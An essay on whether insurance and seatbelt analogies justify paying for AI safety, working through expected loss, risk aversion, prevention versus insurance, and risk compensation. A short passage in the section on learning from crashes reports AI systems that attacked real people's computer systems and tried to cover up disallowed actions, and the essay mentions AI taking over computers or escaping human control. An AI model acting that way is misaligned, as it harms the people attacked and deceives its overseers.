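# Insurance and seatbelt analogies for paying the cost of AI safety

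## The insurance and seatbelt arguments for AI safety

The insurance and seatbelt arguments for AI safety are arguments by analogy that society should pay to guard against a disaster from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), even if the disaster will probably never happen. People insure houses that will probably never burn and wear seatbelts on trips that will probably end safely, and most consider these precautions sensible.

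The disaster here is an AI catastrophe, meaning harm from advanced AI on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The worry centres on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost all intellectual work. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that nobody yet knows how to make such a system behave as its developers intend. People who share the worry call for precautions, which include anything done to lower the chance or the size of an AI catastrophe, from safety research to a legal ban. In the insurance analogy, the premium is whatever society gives up for a precaution.

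Step by step, the argument is this:

1. An AI catastrophe would be an enormous loss.
2. The probability of one is not negligible.
3. The precaution lowers that probability, or makes the loss smaller.
4. The premium is small beside the expected loss.
5. So we should pay the premium.

Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If a $300,000 house has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning to the ground this year, the expected loss is $300 a year. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) applies the same calculation to lives, writing that mathematicians would save over eight million lives in expectation if they could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, with eight billion people at risk. If the risk were 5% and research cut it by a thousandth of its value, the expected number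 of lives saved would be 400,000.

Step 4 should compare the premium with only the part of the expected loss that the precaution removes, because few precautions remove the whole risk. A sprinkler that halved the fire risk in the $300,000 house would save $150 a year in expected damage, and a broken one would save nothing, however bad the fire.

The premium on an ordinary policy is easy to work out. *Preventing the Terminator Scenario*, a post in an investment newsletter, describes someone with a 1% chance of dying over the next ten years who wants $10 million of life insurance. The expected payout is $100,000, so the cover costs $10,000 a year. A real insurer would charge more, to pay its staff and shareholders. People who insure their houses therefore usually pay more than their expected loss, though far less than the loss itself. They do so willingly because one ruinous bill hurts more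 than many small ones. This helps the case for AI precautions if anything, but it also makes home insurance a poor illustration of step 4 as people usually put it. The premium for AI safety is harder to work out, because it includes time and the forgone benefits of AI as well as money.

Economists compare money with lives using the value of a statistical life, the amount officials assign to preventing one expected death, rather than to any particular person's life. In the United States it is about $10 million. At that rate, lowering one person's risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000, and doing so for a hundred people, which prevents one death on average, is worth $10 million.

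### What the everyday cases settle

For a house or a car, the premises are facts a person can look up. Insurers keep records of fires, engineers crash-test cars with dummies, and the price of the policy is on the bill. These everyday cases make the inference obvious: it can be reasonable to pay for protection that one will probably never need. A homeowner who has paid premiums for thirty years without a fire hasn't made a mistake by buying insurance.

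Hardly anyone denies that extinction would be an enormous loss, so the premise about size needs little defense when the argument is applied to AI. The premises about probability, effectiveness and cost need evidence specific to AI, because facts about house fires don't support them.

Estimates of the probability differ widely. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher said 5%. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees "no consensus that we face existential risks from AI". Either number would be far more than enough to support the argument, but neither is based on anything like a record of past fires.

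It is even harder to judge whether the precaution works. Unlike someone who buckles a seatbelt, someone who funds research on controlling superintelligence is paying for a device that doesn't exist yet and that the research may not produce.

Opponents of regulation usually attack the premium. McGinnis contrasts doubtful risks with "the certainty of substantial benefits" that regulation would delay, so in his view the premium is large and certain while the loss is speculative. Bengio accepts that slowing AI down could mean forgoing extraordinary growth, but thinks it may still be worthwhile to "find the cure for cancer a bit later" if the alternative is a risk of everyone dying. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* follows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in proposing that, where a catastrophe is possible, regulators should look for the least costly way to achieve their ends, without first having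 to show that the benefits exceed the costs. The smallest premium that achieves those ends could still be very large.

### Who has made the comparison, and for what

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from advanced technology, makes the simplest version of the home insurance argument. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* argues that to support "a modest investment in AI safety research", people need only believe that the risks are "merely non-negligible", just as with "a modest investment in home insurance". The precaution it proposes is a modest amount of research. When it was written, most people who worried about superhuman AI guessed that it was still decades off, and they weren't asking anyone to stop building it. After a think tank accused people like them of Luddism, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, wrote in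 *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015) that their goal was "not to slow down AI research" but to make sure that it could continue.

In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for secular solstice gatherings, Daniel Speyer uses the seatbelt to answer the charge that AI safety depends on Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a huge enough stake makes it seem rational to act on an absurdly small probability. He replies that probabilities can get quite low before that problem arises. He puts the chance of a serious crash on a short drive at around one in a hundred million, without giving a source, and notes that wearing a belt is "still positive EV under most value systems" (EV is expected value). He is defending work on AI safety in general, and the comparison doesn't favour research over regulation or a ban. Speyer also argues that if humanity's chance of survival is itself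 minute, appeals to how bright the future could be are just as Pascalian. The same objection applies to anyone who defends a precaution with almost no chance of working by pointing to the size of the stakes.

More recent writers have drawn the analogy with insurers instead of homeowners. The American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) argues that it "should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks." This precaution is official risk assessment, which is closer to testing than to any limit on development. The comparison suits his purpose because an attack that has never happened resembles an AI catastrophe more than a kitchen fire does. Still, insurers can start from past terrorist attacks on cities.

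Cristian Trout, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist propose insurance as a policy for AI safety as well as using it as a comparison. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes the fire insurance company, owned by its policyholders, that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752 in Philadelphia, where wooden houses "had a nasty habit of burning down". According to the paper, the company paid claims but also encouraged building in brick and spread good fire-prevention habits. Trout, Dattani and Kvist want insurers to act as private regulators of AI by rewarding careful developers in the same way. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) develops the idea into a mutual insurer for the leading AI companies that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research.

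Elon Musk, by contrast, has argued that AI is unlike cars. In 2017 he told a meeting of American state governors that AI threatens the survival of civilization, which "car accidents, airplane crashes, faulty drugs, or bad food" never did (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*). He called for early regulation because he thought that regulators who wait for accidents before they write rules will be too late with AI. His proposal included a regulator who could tell every company to pause and make sure that its work was safe.

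None of these writers uses insurance or seatbelts to argue for a ban, and some who want to stop superintelligence reject the framing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, on a page headed *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, they approve of "society taking justified risks" and deny that their case rests on "some tiny amount of risk". They think the danger is extreme and disaster is the default outcome. The insurance analogy is of little use to someone who believes this, because an insured house will probably be fine.

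### Attention, prudence and price

People put these comparisons to three uses, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

The least demanding argument shows that unlikely losses can matter. One good example is enough, because it only has to refute the claim that we can safely ignore anything that probably won't happen. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) proposes his title as a slogan for the principle that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. He was answering an editorial in the journal *Nature* that had told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven after managers had overruled engineers who warned that cold would damage the rubber seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic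 failure, but when the physicist Richard Feynman asked the agency's engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100.

Price then chooses commercial aviation's standard, roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a "very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk from AI. The principle is sound, but the number is shakier. It is a risk per flight, and nobody has said whether the equivalent of a flight in AI development is a model release, a decade or something else. The total risk depends heavily on the answer. Price also borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's point that which way to lean depends on which mistake is worse. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart patients so as not to miss a real one, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go so as not to convict the innocent. This principle favours caution about AI most clearly when the consequences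 of a false alarm are minor.

A speaker can also use the comparison to illustrate prudence, as the Future of Life Institute does when it likens research funding to home insurance, or as anyone does who tells an audience that sensible people wear seatbelts. Prudence here means spending something now, before you know whether you'll need it. Russell and Tegmark explain why this applies to AI: the hardest safety questions may take decades to answer. The comparison doesn't establish how much a government should spend, and it doesn't imply that AI development should stop, since prudent drivers wear seatbelts and still drive.

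The third use of the analogies is as evidence that a particular policy is worth its price, and only this use needs the numbers to match. In Speyer's seatbelt example, complete protection against a 1-in-100-million chance of death is worth ten cents at $10 million per statistical life. Fastening the belt is worthwhile because it takes only a couple of seconds. The example doesn't show that an expensive measure is worthwhile, which would require a separate calculation for that measure.

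High spending on AI safety may still be justified, but showing this requires estimates specific to AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models risky AI and economic growth. In its model, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid AI doom, even using the low probabilities given by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic. Most households spend a smaller share of their income on home insurance. The model also assumes that the spending would guarantee a good outcome. The planner would pay less if it removed only part of the risk.

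The cheapest precautions are research on how to make systems do what their makers intend and attempts by officials or insurers to estimate the danger. These leave AI development much as it is. Testing before release costs more, since a company may have to wait for the results and then fix what the testers find. Regulation adds legal duties and penalties, and can keep some products off the market. Stronger measures hold AI back on purpose. Pacing slows the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A pause temporarily halts the development of more capable AI, and a ban prohibits building superintelligence, with no fixed end date. At this end of the range, most of the premium is the good that the missing AI would have done in the meantime, perhaps including cures for the sick, rather than money. This is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to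 risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

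## How insurance differs from preventing a loss

People propose AI safety measures, from research to a ban, to prevent a catastrophe. Fire insurance pays the owner after a fire, and a seatbelt makes a crash easier to survive, but neither makes the event itself less likely. Someone who uses both as analogies for AI safety is therefore comparing different kinds of protection, and a good reason to buy one kind may be a poor reason to buy another.

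### Transfer, reduction and prevention

Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker's *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972) distinguishes three ways to deal with a possible loss. Risk transfer, which they called market insurance, means that someone else pays after the loss, but the loss remains just as likely. Loss reduction makes the loss smaller if it happens. They called this self-insurance, a confusing label for something like a sprinkler. Prevention, which they called self-protection, makes the loss less likely.

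The table classifies the usual examples, as well as a pause in AI development and AI alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what their makers intend.

| Precaution | What it changes | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Fire insurance | Who pays for the damage | Risk transfer |
| Sprinkler | How far a fire spreads | Loss reduction |
| Seatbelt | How badly a crash injures the wearer | Loss reduction |
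| Careful driving | How often crashes happen | Prevention |
| AI alignment research | The chance that an advanced system turns against human interests | Prevention |
| Pause in AI development | The chance that such a system arrives before anyone can control it | Prevention |

Whether a measure counts as prevention depends on which loss is meant. A seatbelt reduces the loss from a crash, but it also makes the driver's death less likely, so it counts as preventing that loss. Likewise, a bunker that kept a few thousand people alive through an AI disaster would reduce the loss from the disaster and prevent extinction. A pause in AI development counts as prevention only if people use the time to get closer to controlling superintelligence. Otherwise, it postpones the danger without reducing it.

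Countries face the same choices, except that they can rarely buy insurance from anyone. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, imagine an island that floods every other year. The islanders can build dikes, which is prevention. Six-foot dikes would reduce the floods to one every sixth year, and fifteen-foot dikes to one every eleventh. They can also store food in dry years to eat when the flood comes, which is loss reduction. Dikes make it easier to build up the stockpile, because the islanders can spread the saving over ten dry years instead of one. In the model, a government that overlooks this benefit builds too few dikes, and under some conditions it builds none. Ihori and McGuire conclude that governments give too much attention to cushioning disasters and too little to making them less likely. With floods, this means relying too much on a measure that still helps, but a stockpile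 would not help at all against extinction because no one would be left to use it.

### Extinction leaves nobody to collect

People buy life insurance for the family who will outlive them. The family need an insurer who still has money and a court that will make the insurer pay. Extinction would remove the family, the insurer and the court at once, so nobody can transfer the risk of it. Nobody can reduce the size of the loss either, because a measure that kept some people alive would have prevented extinction. Every precaution against extinction, whether a research grant or an international treaty, is therefore prevention.

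People might survive a permanent loss of human control, but an insurance payout would then depend on banks and courts that people no longer controlled. Loss reduction is more useful against smaller disasters. For example, a power company that keeps manual controls limits the damage a misbehaving AI system could do to the grid.

In law, a person is judgment-proof if they could not pay what a court awarded against them. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, describes existential risk as an extreme case of this, since hardly anyone would be left to hold to account. Governments have often stepped in where private insurers would not cover a risk alone. For example, the American government helps cover insurers' losses from terrorism and nuclear operators' losses from accidents. But Trout notes that governments would also be judgment-proof in an existential catastrophe.

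Trout nevertheless proposes a compulsory "AI Disaster Insurance Program". Developers would pay the government a fee each time they trained a very large model, and the fee would rise with the danger as estimated by a panel of experts. No one could claim for extinction under this scheme. Its purpose is to give developers a reason to be careful and to raise money for safety research. Trout says it could also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm or risk they impose on others. That seems the better description, because the scheme uses insurance pricing to encourage prevention. Its merits depend on whether the fees would change what developers do.

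### Why people pay more than the expected loss

Suppose a woman owns the $300,000 house with a 1-in-1,000 risk of fire and also has $100,000 in savings. A policy priced at her expected loss of $300 is actuarially fair, meaning the insurer would break even on average, but she would willingly pay a good deal more.

Economists explain this with utility, a number that stands for how well off a person is in a given outcome. A risk-averse person gains less utility from each extra dollar than from the one before. A common way to represent this is to let utility be the natural logarithm of wealth (written ln), so that a dollar matters four times as much to someone with $100,000 as to someone with $400,000. Without insurance, the owner's expected utility is

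0.999 × ln(400,000) + 0.001 × ln(100,000).

With a policy that costs *m* dollars and covers all the damage, she has the same wealth whether or not the house burns, and her utility is

ln(400,000 − *m*).

The two are equal when *m* is about $554, which is the most she would pay and almost twice the expected loss. If an insurer charges her $400, both sides benefit. She gives up money when she is comfortable and receives it after losing most of what she owns, when each dollar does her much more good.

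People buy insurance against being short of money, which isn't the same as insuring what they care about. Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, analysed this difference for things that money can't replace, such as health or the life of a child. In one of their examples, a household insures each member for the income they bring in, plus the cost of a funeral. By that reasoning it would buy no life insurance on a small child, who brings in nothing and costs a lot, yet the same parents might sell the house to save the child's life. Cook and Graham prove that for irreplaceable things that people value more as they grow richer, the cover someone would buy at a fair price is less than the proper value of protection. Household spending on insurance is therefore a bad guide to what households should spend on staying alive, and in this respect the analogy understates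 the value of precautions against extinction.

### Why the argument doesn't carry over to prevention

The fact that cautious people overpay for insurance does not mean they should overpay for prevention too. Ehrlich and Becker remarked that prevention, unlike insurance, "does not redistribute income" (quoted in Peter 2024, *The economics of self-protection*). If a homeowner pays for safer wiring and her house burns anyway, she has less money after the fire than if she had done nothing.

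This makes no difference when prevention is perfect. A measure that removed the 1-in-1,000 risk entirely would leave the owner in the same position as full insurance, so she would again pay up to $554. *Willingness to pay, surplus and Insurance policy under dual theory* (Saidi, 2022) proves in general that a risk-averse person will pay more than the expected loss to eliminate a risk. This is not guaranteed when some of the risk remains.

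Take the same owner with the same $400,000, but suppose that her house stands in the path of a wildfire and has a 90% chance of burning. A contractor offers to clear the brush around it, which would lower the chance to 80%. This cuts her expected loss by $30,000, and a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome, would pay up to that amount. The most our owner would pay is the *m* that solves

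0.8 × ln(100,000 − *m*) + 0.2 × ln(400,000 − *m*) = 0.9 × ln(100,000) + 0.1 × ln(400,000),

which is about $15,100. Four times out of five the house will burn even after the work, and the contractor's bill will then come out of her last $100,000. The caution that made her overpay for insurance now makes her offer only half of what the brush clearing is worth on average.

Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984, published 1985) showed in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* that people who are more averse to risk spend more on reducing the size of a loss but don't necessarily spend more on preventing it. According to Peter, the paper is now the second most cited on prevention.

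Peter illustrates the puzzle with an offer that looks neutral. Someone who has 200 faces a 65% chance of losing 100, and can pay 30 to lower the chance to 35%. Expected final wealth is 135 either way, and the variance, the usual measure of spread, is also the same. But the worst outcome is 70 if they accept, compared with 100 if they decline. A person who particularly dislikes a small chance of a very bad result will turn the offer down, as would our homeowner with her logarithmic utility.

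When a loss is unlikely, the original intuition is right, and a cautious person will pay more for prevention than the expected saving. If safer wiring halved the owner's 1-in-1,000 risk of fire, the expected saving would be $150, and she would pay about $277 for the wiring. She will probably have no fire, so the money will probably come out of a comfortable $400,000. For small reductions in risk, she pays more than the expected saving as long as the chance of fire is below about 28%, and less when it is higher. Peter credits Jullien, Salanié and Salanié (1999) with the general result that greater risk aversion raises spending on prevention only if the loss is unlikely enough. He adds that the threshold depends on people's preferences, so it is hard to say in practice where it lies.

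If an AI catastrophe were a purely financial loss, these results would mean that someone like this homeowner should pay more than the expected saving for a small reduction in the risk if they accepted the median researcher's estimate of 5%, but less if they agreed with Irving that the chance is about 50%. Peter cites Briys and colleagues, who found that the link between caution and prevention is even less definite when the preventive measure may fail, as alignment research may. He also reports a theorem by Sweeney and Beard that, for any two people, each would spend more than the other on some preventive measure. So an appeal to prudence can't settle how much anyone should spend on prevention, even among people who agree on the odds.

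### The dead have no use for money

The wildfire example works because the owner survives the fire and misses the money, which someone who dies would not. The more likely you are to die, the less you expect to lose by spending your money, so the more you will pay for a given improvement in your chances of survival. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) call this the "dead-anyway" effect in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*.

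Pratt and Zeckhauser consider a player who must play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver and may pay to have one bullet removed. They argue that a rational player should pay more to remove one of four bullets than to remove the only bullet, though people tend to think the opposite. With four bullets, three would remain, so the player would have an even chance of dying anyway and having no further use for the money.

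People can be willing to pay much more to reduce a risk of death when that risk is already high. In one example, a person with wealth of 50 would pay 15.7, almost a third of it, to cut the risk from 25% to 18.75%. Starting from a risk of 75%, the same person would pay about 25.5, more than half of his wealth, for a cut of the same size. In the wildfire example, by contrast, a high chance of loss made the owner willing to pay less.

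Pratt and Zeckhauser also describe an effect that works against this one. A person who spends a lot on safety gets poorer, so each further dollar is harder to give up. A town beside a toxic dump might pay $1 million to prevent a tenth of an expected death, but a typical person who faced that one-in-ten risk alone would be unlikely to spend $1 million to remove it. Everyone shares the risk of extinction, so a modest safety programme would cost each person very little, and this effect would hardly matter. It would matter for a precaution that took a large part of everyone's income.

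People's concern for their families poses a more serious challenge. Breyer and Felder (2002), in *The Dead-Anyway Effect Revis(it)ed*, show that the dead-anyway effect can reverse for someone whose heirs depend on earnings that would stop at death. If he can't buy life insurance, his family may need each dollar more after he dies than he needs it now, and a higher risk of death then makes him less willing to spend on survival. They also cite a questionnaire study by Smith and Desvousges (1987) in which people mostly offered more for a reduction in risk when the starting risk was smaller. The objection is a good one for a parent with a mortgage, but it fails for extinction because the heirs would die too.

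Pratt and Zeckhauser also recommend that governments correct for the dead-anyway effect before deciding what to spend. A dying patient may sensibly spend everything on a slim chance of a cure, but public money comes from taxpayers who will mostly live and have other uses for it. This correction matters when a few people are in much greater danger than the rest. It isn't needed for extinction, where taxpayers and beneficiaries are the same people and face the same risk. The dead-anyway effect is therefore a sound reason to pay somewhat more to avoid extinction, and a stronger reason there than in the medical cases for which economists devised it.

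A moderate risk of extinction doesn't add much to what people will pay for safety. In Breyer and Felder's simplest model, with no heirs and no insurance, the amount a person will pay for a small improvement in the chance of survival is inversely proportional to that chance. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million for people in little danger, it becomes about $10.5 million when everyone faces a 5% risk of extinction, and $20 million when the risk is 50%. Even these figures are on the high side, since some of the money spent on safety would otherwise have bought things people could enjoy before the catastrophe.

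### Nobody outside to share the loss

Home insurance also depends on other people's houses not burning at the same time. If an insurer covers 10,000 houses like the one above, and the fires are unrelated, it can expect about 10 fires a year, with between 4 and 16 in most years. With a million houses, it can expect about 1,000 fires, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than 6 or 7%. Because of this law of large numbers, each owner can swap a small chance of ruin for a predictable bill, and the insurer needs only a moderate reserve for bad years.

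Now suppose that all 10,000 houses stand in one dry valley, and the danger is a single firestorm with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of destroying them all. Each owner's risk and the total expected loss of $3 million a year are the same as before, but the actual loss in any year is either nothing or $3 billion. An insurer who charged the fair premium would need a thousand years of income to cover the firestorm. Insurers deal with correlated losses by buying cover from reinsurers, who spread the cost among investors far from the valley. Cook and Graham state that this requires a large group of potential insurers whose combined wealth is the same whether or not the loss occurs. Such a group exists for a valley but not for a disaster that strikes every country at once, because payments between victims would only redistribute the loss.

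The lack of a pool can be a reason to spend more on prevention. Cook and Graham borrow an example from Zeckhauser about a community that has one $10,000 fire a year and no fire insurance. The community finds it worthwhile to rent a fire engine for $12,000 a year, because each household fears being the one that loses everything. If the households could insure one another, the engine would be worth only $10,000 to them. The same logic applies to smaller AI disasters that would hit everyone at once and leave the survivors much poorer, such as an attack by AI systems that wrecked power grids on every continent. Nobody could insure the whole world against that, so as long as it is fairly unlikely, it makes sense to pay more than the expected loss to prevent it. This is the best case for applying to AI the homeowner's willingness to pay more than the expected loss.

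The case for paying more than the expected loss depends on someone surviving it. The homeowner pays up to $554 to avoid an expected loss of $300 because a fire would leave her alive and poor, whereas extinction would leave no survivors. The value of a statistical life already includes people's dread of death, which is far greater than their dread of losing a house. Economists estimate that value largely from the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs, and those workers fear death as much as anyone else. Pricing eight billion lives at that rate and then adding a margin for risk aversion would count the same fear twice. Some people believe that the death of everyone would be worse than the same number of separate deaths, because it would also rule out all later generations. They may be right, but that is a reason to enter a larger loss in the calculation, not to add a margin for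 risk aversion.

For extinction, then, we still have to compare a precaution's full cost with the expected loss it removes, plus a small addition for the dead-anyway effect. This comparison can justify a great deal of spending. But if a precaution fails it, nobody can defend that precaution by pointing out that sensible people pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss.

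## Why a seatbelt is worth wearing, and what an AI equivalent would need

The expected harm a seatbelt prevents far outweighs the few seconds it takes to buckle. *Seat belts*, a research summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that seatbelts reduce the risk of death by 45% for people in the front seats of cars, and by 60% in SUVs, vans and pickups.

### What buckling up is worth

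*Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) estimated that about one in every 3.5 million trips by an American car user ended in a fatal accident. At $10 million per statistical life, removing that risk would be worth $2.86 a trip, so a belt that removes 45% of it is worth about $1.29. Four seconds spent putting on the belt are worth about three cents to someone who values their time at $30 an hour.

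Roads are safer now. *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, gives an estimated 36,640 deaths for the year, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. That is about one death for every nine million ten-mile trips, which makes the belt worth about 50 cents a trip. This figure is rough because the death rate includes pedestrians and passengers, which overstates the danger to a typical driver, but it also averages over mostly belted drivers, which understates the danger to an unbelted one. If nine in ten people wear belts and belts cut the risk by 45%, an unbelted person's risk is about 1.7 times the average.

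Belts also prevent injuries. Slovic and his colleagues put the chance of a disabling injury at one in 100,000 trips, and belts roughly halve the risk of a moderate to critical injury in a car. If avoiding a disabling injury is worth $100,000, this adds 50 cents a trip to the value of wearing a belt, at the 1978 injury rate.

A seatbelt is so cheap to use that a driver hardly needs to know how well it works. At today's risk, it would be worth three cents a trip even if it prevented only 3% of deaths. A device that cost a dollar a trip would have to prevent about 90% of them, and a sensible driver would want to see evidence of that first. The belt is less of a bargain when the risk is small enough. At Speyer's much lower estimate of the risk, a real belt would be worth at most 4.5 cents a trip, barely more than the cost of the time it takes to use.

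Measuring the belt's effect took care. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, 48% of the people who died in crashes in 2015 weren't wearing belts, although NHTSA's *Seat Belts Save Lives* puts belt use at about 90% in the same period. If the belt were the only difference between belted and unbelted people, the unbelted tenth would account for about 17% of the deaths. Unless the surveys overstate belt use, people who leave their belts off must also have more crashes or worse ones. A simple comparison of death rates would therefore count the effect of belt wearers' caution as an effect of the belt. In the 1980s, the physicist Leonard Evans avoided this problem by comparing drivers and front passengers who had been in the same crashes, some belted and some not, a method that needs data from thousands of fatal crashes.

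### One trip or forty thousand

Ford offered seatbelts as a $9 option in 1956, and few buyers took it. The price was clearly not the problem, because a driver who wore one on 800 trips a year for ten years would have gained about $10,000 in safety. That estimate uses the 1978 level of risk and today's value of a statistical life.

Slovic and his colleagues thought people ignored seatbelts because the danger on any single trip is close to zero, and nobody has time to worry about every remote danger. Each safe trip then rewards drivers who went without a belt, since wearing one would have brought them some discomfort and no visible benefit. The same could happen to AI developers, since a company that skips a safety test and has no accident saves money and concludes that skipping tests is fine.

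To see whether a longer view would help, they divided 79 volunteers, mostly students at the University of Oregon, into two groups. One group read the odds for a single trip, and the other read the odds for 40,000 trips, or about fifty years of driving. Over that many trips, the chance of a fatal accident is about 1% and the chance of a disabling injury is about 33%. In the single-trip group, 4 of 41 people (about 10%) thought the information would change how often they wore a belt, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear a belt more often. Support for a law requiring belts or airbags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

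The experiment did not test framing alone. The single-trip group also read that belts were unnecessary, while the lifetime group read that they were important, so some of the difference may come from this advice. The volunteers also reported only what they expected to do. Still, the arithmetic supports the researchers' main point that taking the long view changes how attentive people are. It doesn't change whether the belt is worth wearing, because 40,000 trips multiply the benefit and the time it takes equally.

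They had found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment on insurance. Players in a farm management game could insure against five hazards with the same expected loss, at a premium of $500 each. Only 33% insured against the rarest, which had a 1-in-500 chance of costing them the farm, while 73% insured against a 1-in-4 chance of losing $1,980. Economic theory predicts the opposite, since losing the farm is the one loss they couldn't absorb.

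The history of insurance and seatbelts complicates the claim that everyone already accepts the logic behind them. Slovic and his colleagues quote the head of the federal insurance programme telling the Senate in 1972 that most people bought fire insurance only after lenders insisted on it. Governments also had to make seatbelts compulsory. The United States required them in new cars from 1968, the Australian state of Victoria made people wear them in 1970, and New York became the first American state to do so in 1984. Both are sensible precautions, but they are poor evidence that people will take such precautions unprompted.

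### Learning from crashes

By the time Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, cars had killed more than a million Americans. Engineers could learn from those crashes because each one killed only a few people, leaving others to study the wreckage and change the design.

Some people expect AI to become safe in much the same way, as developers release systems, find out what goes wrong and fix it. This is already happening with smaller, nonfatal failures. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigate misbehaviour by examining the models' internal workings. The cases include AI systems that attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

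Musk calls for early regulation because he expects the opposite. Extinction would leave no one to investigate, and after a permanent loss of control people couldn't apply the lessons.

Both views can be right, because they are about different losses. Which view applies to a given loss depends on whether small failures come before it and have the same causes. A company that catches a chatbot lying can learn about lying chatbots, but it may learn much less about how a system would behave if it could take over the company's computers, since no earlier system has had that option. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) judged that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. Motorists don't face this problem, because crashes in next year's cars will be much like crashes in this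 year's.

### Do belts make people drive worse?

Safety devices may also lead people to take more risks, an effect known as risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that belted drivers feel safer and so drive faster or less carefully. He used earlier trends to project how many Americans would have died on the roads without the safety standards of the 1960s, and found that about as many had actually died. He concluded that the standards had saved people in cars, but that more accidents and more pedestrian deaths had cancelled the gain.

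If a seatbelt cuts a driver's risk of dying in a crash by 45%, driving less carefully because of the belt would cancel that benefit only if it raised the driver's rate of serious crashes by 82%. But any increase in that rate would leave pedestrians worse off.

The economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested Peltzman's claim in 2003 with data on belt use and deaths in every American state from 1983 to 1997. Because states passed belt laws at different times, Cohen and Einav could separate the effect of belts from other changes on the roads. They found that higher belt use reduced total deaths, with no significant increase in deaths among pedestrians and others outside the car, which riskier driving would have caused. The reduction in total deaths was much smaller than NHTSA's estimates implied, possibly because the people who buckled up in response to the laws were already careful drivers.

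Risk compensation is real, however. In a go-kart experiment that Fredrick Streff and Scott Geller published in 1988, drivers who started without a belt and then put one on sped up more than drivers who had been belted throughout. In the road data, the effect appears too small to cancel the benefit of belts, but those data don't show how a company would respond to an AI safety technique. Drivers mostly want to reach the same destination with or without a belt, whereas an AI company might use a better safety technique to justify building a more powerful system.

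### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* (2025) that safety work could make matters worse even if nobody becomes careless. They imagine a climber who is bound to fall sooner or later. She is still close to the ground and wants chalk for her grip. Giving it to her would do her harm, because it would only let her climb to a height where falling is deadly.

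The argument about AI has the same structure. Its premises are that AI will at some point cause a disaster (defined as one that kills at least 10,000 people), that the outcome will be worse if AI is more powerful by then, and that safety work postpones the first disaster until AI has become more powerful. If all three are true, we should expect safety work to do more harm than good.

A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a disaster this year would kill 10,000 people, and each further year of progress raises that number by half. If there is a 50% chance of disaster every year until one happens, the expected number of deaths in the first disaster is 20,000. If safety work cuts the yearly chance to 40%, the expected number rises to 40,000, because the disaster will probably come later.

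The calculation counts only the first disaster. If companies kept building after it, and each year brought the same chance of another, the safety work would cut expected deaths by a fifth every year. So the argument works only if the first disaster stops AI development, or at least changes it a great deal. Cappelen and colleagues consider the objection that people would learn from a serious failure, and reply that their reasoning would apply again to the next climb. That reply holds only if each fall returns the climber to the ground, but an AI company still has its models and engineers after an accident.

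Optimists can also deny that a disaster is certain. If safety work halved the yearly chance each year, starting from 50%, there would be a 29% chance that no disaster ever happened, and expected deaths in the first one would be about 10,500. The chance of a disaster would then be falling faster than its size was growing. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that safety work can sustain this pace. They argue that safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, and that preventing every disaster takes much more precision than causing one. Even if AI helps with defence, the defence may sometimes fail, and one failure could be enough. These are good reasons to doubt that AI will ever be perfectly safe, but they don't show that a disaster is certain.

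A third reply is to limit the damage when something goes wrong. The three philosophers accept that this can help. Their example is handholds on the cliff, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down. But they think the same human errors will make such measures less effective against the worst disasters. They also concede that their argument weakens if damage has a maximum. Extinction is close to that maximum. Once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, a later disaster can hardly be much worse than an earlier one, so safety work that lowers the chance of disaster is worth having.

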